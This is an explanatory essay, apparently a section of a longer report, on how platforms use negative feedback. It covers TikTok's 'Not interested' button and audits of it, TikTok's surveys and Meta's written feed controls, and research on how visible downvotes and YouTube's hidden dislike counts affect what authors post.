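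Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the Northeastern researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as promised is a dark pattern, meaning a deceptive design, and breaks the EU's Digital Services Act. TikTok had not responded when the article appeared. His argument depends on what TikTok promised. According to Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a leaflet on TikTok's controls, pressing the button stops recommendations of similar videos, topics and trends. Grover and Wang describe it more narrowly, as a way to avoid videos from one creator or with a certain sound. A topic's return is hard to reconcile with Netsafe's description, even if the user has since watched some videos on it, but it doesn't contradict Grover and Wang's, which doesn't cover topics.

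### People who skip on purpose

The automated accounts pressed or skipped with perfect consistency, but people mix the two. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* interviewed 34 people, most of them users of Douyin (TikTok's Chinese counterpart) or Xiaohongshu (a Chinese app for sharing posts and videos). Of these, 21 had marked posts as "Not interested", and 20 had deliberately ignored posts or swiped past them to influence the algorithm, which the study calls "intentional implicit feedback". Other examples of such feedback include searching for a new subject to crowd out an old one (19 people) and leaving the app for a while (12), which one participant described as letting the system cool down.

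People chose between these methods according to their goal. To get rid of inappropriate content, they used explicit signals such as the button in 10 of 12 coded instances. To get more variety, they used intentional implicit signals in 24 of 29. One woman swiped past posts instead of marking them "Not interested" because she feared that too many marks would keep a post from people who needed it.

This makes skips harder to interpret, because a platform that treats them all as mild boredom will underrate the ones people mean as instructions, and treating them all as instructions would make it overreact to the rest. Two participants noticed that they had to press the "Not interested" button several times before similar content clearly declined, and one of them began using it less because related posts kept appearing.

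People who struggle with their feeds don't always use the strongest signal available. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users who had tried to avoid certain content. Nine scrolled away quickly, and only two used "Not interested", which they said was hard to find. One participant said a single search had shaped her feed for five weeks. She filtered out words such as "bride" and "engagement", but wedding videos with other hashtags still reached her.

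Vera and Ghosh call this experience "algorithmic persistence". They recruited people who had unwanted content to complain about, so the interviews can't show how common it is. The interviews took place in the winter of 2022–23, and Netsafe says TikTok's filters now also cover similar words and slang.

The complaints are consistent with the Northeastern experiment. Its researchers point out that pressing the button can have a statistically significant effect and still do less than a user expects. Their test accounts also had only one interest each and never liked, shared or followed anything. Nor did the accounts develop new interests, whereas a real person might push cooking out of the feed by discovering something they like more.

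### How quickly findings about TikTok age

Even a careful audit describes TikTok only as it was at the time. In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with automated accounts, more than three years after the first of those experiments (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in the new one watching videos had the strongest effect. Watching a video past the three-quarter mark had previously made little difference, but in 2025 playing it four times had a strong effect.

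Some of this change may not be real. When the researchers requested the data TikTok held on their accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for genuine accounts that people used only through the website, so following may have seemed to have a weak effect because the website wasn't recording it. The Northeastern team used the phone app, which recorded these actions normally.

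Mosnar and colleagues also found that the choice of similarity measure could change the conclusions. Pairs of accounts that behaved identically had an average hashtag similarity of 10%, compared with 35% in the earlier audit, so comparing single accounts has probably become riskier. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and another fifteen afterwards. Repeating the work took about nine person-months, which helps explain why few people attempt it.

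In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. TikTok adapted much more strongly to an interest in cooking than to one in vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, though it also adapted strongly to US politics. If the reinforcing loop differs this much between topics, we can't use the relapse rates for cooking to predict how readily a conspiracy theory would come back.

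EMARKETER's *Trust in TikTok's growth and algorithm sways after US transition* reports that TikTok's new American operation will license the algorithm from ByteDance, its Chinese developer, and retrain it on American users' data. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, the company hasn't explained whether the retraining covers the whole system or when it will happen. The Northeastern paper cites web pages that its researchers consulted in January 2025, so its experiment may well predate the change. For American users, the effect of pressing "Not interested" could now last longer than it did in the experiment, or wear off sooner.

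## Asking users directly: TikTok's surveys and Meta's written instructions

People seldom press TikTok's "Not interested" button on videos they watch compulsively and regret later. A platform can find out about these videos by asking users. TikTok puts short surveys in the feed and trains a model on the answers, while Meta lets people write down what they want to see.

### Why watching isn't the same as wanting

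Moehring and colleagues compare a feed to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest eats them all, although the guest had hoped to eat healthier food. The guest probably won't refuse the second bowl either, so a host who waits for a refusal will keep refilling it.

Companies have seen the same thing in their own data. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they later say they don't like it. Meta noted in 2022 that some users like a post and then ask to see less of it. Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive, compares such content to a car crash. People look at the crash, but according to Social Media Today, he thinks the vast majority would say no if asked whether they wanted to see another.

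Surveys also reach people who never use the buttons. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. Platforms usually show these surveys to a random sample of users, whereas a small minority of users often accounts for most likes, blocks and reports.

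### How TikTok uses the answers

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two main surveys in TikTok's For You feed. One asks whether the user liked a video they recently watched, with the options "I like it", "I don't like it" and a neutral answer. The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok. Users who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then pick a reason, such as that the video is sexually suggestive, hateful, violent, spammy or uninteresting.

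TikTok surveys too few people for their answers to correct many feeds directly. It therefore trains a neural network to predict how likely any user would be to give each answer about any video. These predictions join the usual ones in the ranking score:

score = w₁ · P("I don't like it") + w₂ · P("sexually suggestive") + … + terms for likes, follows and shares

TikTok doesn't publish the weights, but those for complaints are presumably negative, so a predicted complaint can lower a video's rank even for a user who has never seen a survey.

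The researchers removed one input at a time and found that the user's language, region and device mattered most to the predictions. This suggests that the model may be better at learning what groups of people object to than what a particular person regrets.

### Correcting for people who don't answer

Some users answer nearly every survey and others ignore them, so the answers over-represent the first group. TikTok trains a second model to predict the chance that a user will answer, partly from how many surveys they have answered before. It then weights each answer by 1 divided by that chance, a method called inverse propensity weighting.

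As an invented example, suppose TikTok surveys 500 willing users and 500 reluctant ones.

| Group | Chance of answering | Answers | "I don't like it" | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 40% | 200 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Reluctant | 4% | 20 | 6 | 25 |

Without weights, 26 of 220 answers are negative, or about 12%. Weighting raises the share to (20 × 2.5 + 6 × 25) / 1,000 = 20%, which is the right figure if the people who answered are typical of their groups.

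The people who answer may not be typical. Someone who closes the app in disgust won't answer, and neither will someone too absorbed to stop for a question, even though absorbed viewers are the most important people to survey. The weights can't correct for this if the model has no information that distinguishes these people from those who answer. The weights also magnify careless answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may answer at random, and in the example, a random tap by a reluctant user counts ten times as much as one by a willing user.

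The correction made the predictions more accurate. A standard measure is the chance that the model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen "I don't like it" answer than to a randomly chosen other answer. This rose from 0.74 to 0.77 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.86 among the quarter of users least likely to respond. But on the survey about sexual content, the predictions for that quarter were still 46% too low on average, compared with 74% before the correction.

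### What changed on TikTok

After TikTok launched the system, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate fell by 2.06%.

These results show that the model reduced unwanted content, but not that it found content people regret seeing but don't dislike or report. TikTok rarely had several survey answers from the same person, so it had to use dislikes and reports instead to check how well the model ranked videos for individuals. A model that had only learned to predict dislikes and reports would also do well on this check.

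The effect on engagement is less clear. Yu and colleagues mention significant gains in daily users, but they give no figure for watch time, and their only retention figure, a rise of 0.01%, came from a change to the model's design rather than from introducing surveys.

Neither survey includes a question about regret, though someone can like every video they watch in an evening and still wish they had gone to bed. For the question about suitability, users judge what belongs on TikTok, which is closer to applying an outside standard than to saying what they want for themselves.

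### Choosing the question

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions. They collected about 199,000 answers in 18 countries, including some about videos that people had skipped. They tested how much the answers to each question helped predict whether someone would come back the next day.

| What the survey asked | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|
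| No survey | 78.0% |
| Whether the video matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| Whether it was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
| How likely the user was to return for similar posts | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference. That question is useful to a company that wants people to return, but it detects compulsive viewing poorly, because someone who can't stop watching could honestly answer "very likely". "Worth your time" comes closer to what people would endorse on reflection, but didn't improve the prediction at all. A company that picks its survey question by how well it predicts retention may therefore end up with another measure of use.

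Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted answers to the last question to adjust videos' scores in a live ranking system. A video gets a fixed boost if the chance of a positive answer is above 76%. If the chance is below 38%, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall, so a video at 8% loses three times as much as one at 28%. This penalty is more gradual than Facebook's all-or-nothing rule for borderline nudity. In a 14-day test, reported content fell by 1.36% and "Not interested" feedback by 2.6%, while sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026).

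Facebook asks some Reels viewers how well a video matches their interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rules identified as matching someone's interests actually did. A model trained on the survey answers raised this share to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, low survey ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. But survey answers, like dislikes, can't reveal whether the feed has already shifted a user's interests.

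Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found that asking whether a post makes you angry gets different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get anything but fours and fives on a five-point scale. This may be why YouTube once offered four positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding", and only one negative. Companies can also choose a question to support a decision they have already made. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

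Platforms can't survey users very often without annoying them. Pinterest, which has billions of images, limited one survey about visual appeal to 5,000 of them because it has a policy of not bombarding users with questions. A platform that asks less has to rely more on predicting users' answers. One platform at the workshop reported that predicted and actual answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation.

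### Early losses and later gains

The evidence on signals besides engagement suggests that a good correction can lower engagement at first. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. The Facebook users whose ranking formula had fewer quality terms saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but their activity eventually fell. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, which is too soon to see either reversal.

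Both examples concern quality scores, and there is less evidence for surveys. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this in 2024. TikTok and Meta have since published tiny gains, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that 14 days can't establish long-term value. Surveys can do more to reduce bad content. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by users' predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

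Pinterest also argues that removing clickbait reduces clicks at first but improves retention later. Fortune's *Decision that tanked Pinterest stock price helped make it Gen Z winner* (2025) reports that the company's shares fell 26% after Ready turned off social features for users under 16, and that Gen Z later grew to more than 40% of its users. This is weak evidence about ranking, because the change wasn't to the ranking formula and young people may have joined for other reasons. The episode does show why a listed company's managers might hesitate, since investors can react long before retention improves.

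Moehring and colleagues conclude from other research that platforms can rank by different values with small to moderate losses in engagement. They want platforms to keep a group of users on the old design for at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results, and let an independent auditor check them. This would help a lot because most long-term findings come from the companies, which are presumably more willing to publish successes than failures.

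### Meta's written controls

A company chooses the questions in its surveys, but Meta has also begun to let users raise a subject themselves. In February 2026 it launched "Dear Algo" on Threads, its text-based social network, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes a public post that starts with "Dear Algo" and names what they want to see more or less of, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

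Instagram has a more permanent version called "Your Algorithm", which lists the topics Instagram thinks a user likes and lets them remove topics or type in new ones. It reached American users of Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, in December 2025 (Vanguard, *Instagram users given new algorithm controls*, 2025). It was extended to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June (Social Media Today, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*).

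In October 2026 Meta brought the feature to Facebook. People can describe what they want in their own words, and the feed responds within the same session. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked, which a single press doesn't reveal.

### From a sentence to a ranking

*Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to let people steer their feeds by conversation. The model first interprets the user's request and updates a written profile of their interests. The system then searches for items that match any new interests. Recommenders usually store items as codes or lists of numbers, so another step translates these into descriptions of each item's topic and creator. The language model uses the descriptions and the profile to adjust the ranking.

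*CLEAR* (2026) describes how Instagram serves the interests that people declare. The system looks for matching videos at the retrieval stage, filters out or suppresses unwanted ones, forces some matches into a top slot, and boosts the ranking scores of others. The filter is potentially the strongest correction, because a video it removes can't return to the feed through high predicted engagement.

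Instagram also keeps a record for each interest and reduces the number of matching videos it shows. In a six-day experiment, it updated these records in real time instead of daily. If the reduction depends on how many matching videos a user has already received, this is a negative feedback loop based on exposure, and the change cut its delay from about a day to almost nothing.

One of Instagram's measures of success, "same-day responsiveness", is lenient. It is the share of a user's new interests for which Instagram shows at least one matching video later that day, among people who go on to view more than ten videos. If someone asked for pottery and got one pottery video among 200 others, that request would count as a success. For requests to see less of a topic, Instagram would instead need to count the unwanted videos it still shows.

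Any such count depends on recognising what a video is about. In a check on 137 pairs of videos and interests, Instagram's automated judges agreed with human labels 93% to 98% of the time. But Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes an error. Soon after adding "snowboarding" as an interest, the reporter got a clip labelled "snowboarding" that showed freestyle skiing.

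### What people couldn't ask for

The same reporter tried to ask Instagram for fewer "ads" and got an error message. Instagram accepted "sponsored content" and "AI", although the reporter suspected that "AI" would affect videos about AI rather than videos made with it. When the feature reached the main feed, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) pointed out that people couldn't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Engadget's *Don't like your Facebook feed?* mentions both limits and raises the question of whether Facebook will accept broader requests, such as less AI-generated content.

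So Instagram users could change the topics in their feed but not the balance between friends, strangers and advertisers. That balance probably matters more to Meta's income than whether someone watches snowboarding or pottery, and it also matters to users. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that following accounts used to be a meaningful way for people to shape their experience, but that it "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over the main feed. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that the new access points and features Instagram tested in June left out some of users' biggest requests.

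Meta's announcements for Threads and Facebook give no usage figures, and no outside researcher appears to have published a test of the written controls. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether language models can follow requests to show more or less of a topic, but it is a general benchmark, not an audit of Meta's products. Researchers could test Meta's written controls much as the Northeastern team tested TikTok, by making copies of one account and writing a request on only some of them.

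Social Media Today expects people won't use the feature. Evidence from the 2024 workshop supports this, as most platforms there said only a few per cent of their users touched any control apart from following accounts. Some participants thought a language-model assistant could change this, but others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences. Easier access might help, since one platform had raised participation as much as tenfold through measures such as prompts and more visible controls.

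### A sample or a single user

A survey's main advantage is that a small sample can improve everyone's feed. A written request mostly helps the person who makes it, except on Threads, where others can copy it. If 3% of users write a request and each then sees half as much of what they object to, the average reduction across all users is 1.5%, similar in size to the 2% fall in "inappropriate" answers on TikTok.

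But the two methods help different people. TikTok's model slightly reduces many users' exposure to some videos, mostly ones that many people would object to. A written request can make a large difference to someone with an unusual need, such as a person recovering from an eating disorder who wants to see no recipes. A survey model would be unlikely to learn this, because most people who watch recipes are happy to see more of them.

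Low use of a control doesn't prove that people are happy without it. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A platform could use surveys to choose better defaults, and let people who want something different ask for it in writing.

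### When wishes and choices conflict

A written request, like a press of TikTok's button, can conflict with what the person watches afterwards. Meta says that Facebook combines written requests with what it already knows about people's interests, but doesn't explain which takes priority. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta also hasn't disclosed how it weighs "Dear Algo" requests against other signals or handles conflicting ones.

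On Threads, the request expires after three days. That is long enough for Meta's own examples, such as following a live basketball game or avoiding talk of a television show, but too short for someone trying to give up betting.

The timing of a survey affects what it measures. A question asked straight after a video records people's immediate reaction, but they may regret the whole evening rather than any one video. Some platforms ask about the previous session at the start of the next one, which gives people time to reflect. But the answer doesn't identify which videos were responsible, so it is harder to use in ranking.

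Asking users directly also creates a privacy problem. A "Dear Algo" post is public, so a person who asks for fewer posts about alcohol or pregnancy loss may reveal something private. The controls on Instagram and Facebook don't require a public post, but they give Meta an explicit statement of something it could previously only infer. People with the most sensitive reasons for changing their feeds may therefore be the least willing to explain them. Meta could reassure them by promising to use the text only for ranking and to delete it when the request ends, but its announcements for Threads and Facebook include neither promise.

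## Visible downvotes: how authors respond to them

Public downvotes reach the author as well as the platform, whereas survey answers and written requests go only to the platform. Downvotes may therefore affect what the author posts next, which creates a second feedback loop alongside the one between viewers and the feed. This second loop supports the correction to the feed if downvoted authors improve or post less, and works against it if they post more of the same.

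### Downvotes in four comment sections

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) analyses 42 million comments and 140 million votes from CNN, Breitbart (a political news site), IGN (gaming) and Allkpop (Korean entertainment). The data run from March 2012 to August 2013, before an interface change that hid downvotes.

To measure how bad a reception feels, the researchers first asked 66 people how they would feel about various combinations of votes. The share of upvotes predicted the answers far better than the number of upvotes did. They therefore called a comment's reception negative if it had at least ten votes and its share of upvotes was in the bottom quarter for the site. The cut-off was 73% on CNN and 96% on Breitbart, so a Breitbart comment with 19 upvotes and one downvote counted as badly received.

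Comparing upvoted and downvoted authors directly would mostly show that worse writers get more downvotes, so the researchers trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone. They then paired well-received comments with badly received ones that had almost identical predicted shares. The two authors in each pair also had similar numbers of past comments and similar past votes. On CNN, this produced 35,640 pairs. Before matching, the past share of upvotes was 83% for the well-received authors and 65% for the others. After matching, it was 67% for both.

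The researchers then looked at what the authors did next. For posting frequency, they also matched authors on how often they had posted before.

| Reception of the comment | Posting frequency | Text quality of the next three comments | Votes on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | +30% | Lower | More downvotes |
| Positive | +20% | No consistent change | No significant change |
| No votes | −15% | Not reported | Not reported |

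Downvoted authors did more of what voters had punished, whereas theories of conditioning predict that they would do less. The quality of their text fell by a small but significant amount on all four sites. Voters also became harsher towards them. On CNN, the share of upvotes on their later comments in the same thread was 48 percentage points lower than predicted from the text alone.

### Did the downvotes cause the change?

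These votes were not randomly assigned, and the model of text quality was weak. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual votes, so two comments with the same predicted quality may have seemed very different to readers.

Matching could produce an apparent decline by itself. Before matching, badly received comments on CNN had an average predicted share of 81%, and well-received ones 88.5%. The matched comments averaged 83%, so the downvoted ones were slightly better than usual for their group. If their authors then returned to their usual standard, the downvotes would seem to have made them worse. The same effect should have made upvoted authors appear to improve, but they didn't do so consistently, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

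A heated argument could also make someone post more, write worse and attract downvotes all at once. The researchers reply that the decline appeared in other threads too, and that different people voted on each author's successive comments. That makes a single argument an unlikely cause, but an author's bad mood can last across threads.

A follow-up, *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015), examined moderators' deletions instead of votes. It paired users whose first five comments were of similar quality, as predicted by a model. Moderators had deleted at least four of those comments from one user in each pair and at most one from the other. The users with more deletions wrote worse comments in their next five. The same doubt applies here, since moderators may have seen faults that the model missed.

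### A correction that increases supply

If the 2014 figures are causal, a demotion based on visible downvotes has to exceed a minimum strength to reduce an author's exposure. Suppose a platform cuts the audience of each post by a downvoted author by a fraction d. An author who posts 30% more then reaches 1.3 × (1 − d) times as many people as before. A 10% cut would leave the author with 17% more exposure, and the cut would have to exceed 23% to bring exposure below its original level. An ignored author would post 15% less, so the cut would have to exceed 35% to leave a downvoted author with less exposure than an ignored one.

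These authors also give other people more downvotes, which is a second way for the problem to grow. In an invented example, if every ten downvoted authors caused three more people to become downvoted authors, who responded in the same way, an initial ten would grow to a total of about 14. If every ten caused ten more, the total would keep growing. The study doesn't estimate this number, but one of its correlations suggests that hostility weakens as it spreads, because the people with the worst receptions gave others a higher share of upvotes than they received.

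Some authors may also want negative reactions. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) presents a mathematical model of content moderation that normally assumes negative reactions discourage everyone. If toxic authors enjoy them instead, the model predicts more toxic content. Visible downvotes could then encourage toxic authors while driving away authors the community wants to keep.

### What later studies found

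The most informative later study uses Reddit, where every comment has a public score (upvotes minus downvotes) and every user has a running total called karma. According to Dolan (2026), in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*, Deolankar, Fong and Sriram followed 17,525 users for 61 days. People pay most attention to the first digit of a number, so a fall in karma from 101 to 99 is more noticeable than a fall from 102 to 100, although both are losses of two points. The study compared such cases to separate the effect of noticing a loss from the effect of being the kind of person who attracts downvotes.

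Users who noticed a loss of karma posted more, as in the comment sections, and kept posting in the communities that had downvoted them. Fong says they tend to do this until their karma recovers. This is negative feedback in the engineering sense, but it regulates the author's reputation, and it improves the quality of the discussion only if authors have to write better posts to regain karma.

The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* provides some evidence that after an emotionally intense comment falls below zero, Reddit users tend to write more mildly the next time they mention the topic. The comparison was with comments by the same user that lost points but didn't change sign. The result covers only people who returned to the topic, and the researchers say it may not hold for politics or religion, where a platform would most want it to. It also doesn't directly contradict the 2014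 study, because a milder comment isn't necessarily a better one.

Evidence from reviews and questions is mixed. *Penalty or Reward?* (Shen, Liu and Wang, 2025) found that negative feedback made Amazon reviewers write more often and put in more effort. In the paper's simulation, removing negative feedback reduced effort by about 15% in the short term and 4.5% in the long term. *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation* (Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu, 2023) similarly found that negative feedback led to more frequent and better restaurant reviews. But *Effects of Peer Penalty on Online Community Participation* (Yang, 2020) found that people whose questions attracted downvotes were less likely to ask or answer again, and that those who did post again wrote at greater length. Yang's findings are the reverse of the 2014 result on quantity, and probably on quality too.

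Removing downvotes for everybody is a different test, because it also affects people who only fear getting them. *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) found that a restaurant review platform got fewer but better reviews after it removed downvotes. The paper suggests that some reviewers found the change unfair and that those who stayed tried harder to stand out. *Haters Gonna Hate?* (Khern-am-nuai, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) found that replies in an online forum became more informative after it removed downvotes. By contrast, *Upvotes Downvotes No Votes* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff) found the most demagogic political discussion in Reddit communities with no votes at all, though such communities may differ in other ways.

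Across these studies, there is fairly good evidence that downvotes lead people to post more, with Yang as the main exception, but much less evidence that downvotes make people write worse.

### From comment sections to feeds

Findings from comment sections apply only roughly to recommended feeds. People who read comments have usually come for the article, whereas a video in a feed gets most of its audience from the ranking system. A downvoted commenter can easily post 30% more because a comment takes a minute to write, but a video may take days to make. Many video makers also earn money from views, so they have a reason to respond to lost reach as well as to disapproval.

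In a 2015 study of comment sections, Cheng and colleagues found that users whom moderators later banned got more replies than similarly active users. This is more worrying in a feed, because a formula that rewards replies, like those of Facebook and X, could give such authors a larger audience while other users are voting them down.

### YouTube hides its dislike count

On 10 November 2021, YouTube stopped showing viewers how many people had disliked a video. The button stayed, creators could still see their exact counts, and dislikes still influenced recommendations. YouTube (2021) said it wanted to reduce "dislike attacks", in which people work together to drive up a video's count. In an experiment earlier that year, viewers who could use the button but couldn't see the count were less likely to join in. YouTube also found that attacks were more common on smaller channels. It didn't say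 how large either difference was.

A public count helps an attack because participants can see that others are taking part. It can also influence people outside any campaign. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), researchers gave Reddit posts a single random vote, and one downvote lowered a post's later score on average. This creates a small reinforcing loop among voters, in which an early downvote leads to more, whatever the quality of the post. X's formula avoids this loop by not adding up reports.

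The main objection was that viewers had lost a warning. YouTube acknowledged that some people had used the count to decide whether to watch. The Prindle Institute (2021) described a conflict between protecting small creators from attacks and helping viewers avoid misleading or useless videos. *The Effect of Hiding Dislikes* (Jung, Salminen and Jansen, 2022) reports that YouTube said its tests had shown no meaningful change in viewing, but that Jawed Karim, one of its founders, criticised the decision. Unchanged viewing is a poor test of whether the warning mattered, because YouTube generally counts a view after 30 seconds. Someone who gives up on a useless repair tutorial after two minutes still counts as a view.

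Hiding the count also weakened the private signal. Jung and colleagues compared a large news organisation's videos from September and December 2021. Dislikes fell from 9.2% of all likes and dislikes to 7.4%, and most of the other channels they checked showed a similar pattern. The comparison had no control group, and the news had changed between the two months. If the missing dislikes came from attacks or from people following the crowd, the recommender may have lost little useful information. But people who used to dislike videos to warn others no longer had that reason to press the button, and their dislikes were probably informative.

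### What happened to creators

*Gender Bias, Feedback, and Productivity* (Freimane, 2024) uses YouTube's removal of public dislike counts to study how creators respond to rejection. The counts remained available through YouTube's data service for 34 days after they disappeared from the site, so Freimane could still measure dislikes during that period. Among trending videos in Canada and the United States, women's videos had been getting 43% more dislikes than men's. After the change, dislikes of women's videos fell by 24% relative to men's, allowing for differences in the kinds of videos they made. The relative fall was largest among the most disliked videos, which is consistent with a decline in attacks.

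Women then produced 8.4% more videos relative to men, and demand for their videos rose by 15.5%. The comments didn't become more toxic, so the hostility doesn't seem to have moved there. In Japan and South Korea, where there had been no gender gap in dislikes, Freimane found no such change in output or demand.

These creators made more videos when rejections fell, while the commenters of 2012 and 2013 posted more after being rejected. One explanation is that an attack has little to do with the video, so its target can't learn from it or recover by making better videos. The effort of making another video may matter too. Freimane's figures compare women with men, so they don't show whether YouTube's total output rose. They also can't separate the effect of getting fewer dislikes from the effect of other people no longer seeing them, since creators could still check their own counts.

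### Who should see a rejection

A platform can decide separately whether the ranking system, the author and the audience see a negative signal.

| System | Ranking system | Author | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | Yes | Net score | Net score |
| YouTube dislikes until November 2021 | Yes | Exact count | Exact count |
| YouTube dislikes since then | Yes | Exact count | No |
| Bluesky's planned dislikes | Yes | Apparently not | No |

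Bluesky, a social network similar to X, announced the most private version of the downvote in October 2025. Bluesky's *Progress Update* (2025) says that a dislike will mainly affect the feed of the person who gives it, but may also slightly lower the ranking of replies for others in the same "social neighborhood", meaning people who tend to interact with one another. heise online's *Short message service* infers that authors won't learn who disliked their posts, and says this should ease the fear of bullying that Twitter's earlier test had raised. Bluesky gave no results, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare private downvotes with public ones on the same platform.

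The older evidence gives some reason to expect private signals to restrain authors better than visible downvotes do. An author whose posts quietly lose reach gets fewer responses of any kind, and in the 2014 study, authors who got no response posted less. They would also have no visible score to repair and nobody to retaliate against. But authors can't learn from a rejection they never see, and the Amazon and Reddit studies suggest that some would learn from a visible one. An author who notices a fall in reach may also misjudge the reason, or suspect the platform of suppressing their views.

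YouTube's arrangement is a compromise, since creators can learn from the dislike count without the public seeing it. A platform could test how seeing dislikes affects authors by randomly choosing which authors see theirs, while using every dislike in ranking. Comparing what the two groups posted over the next few months would separate the effect of seeing dislikes from the effect of losing reach, which none of these studies does.
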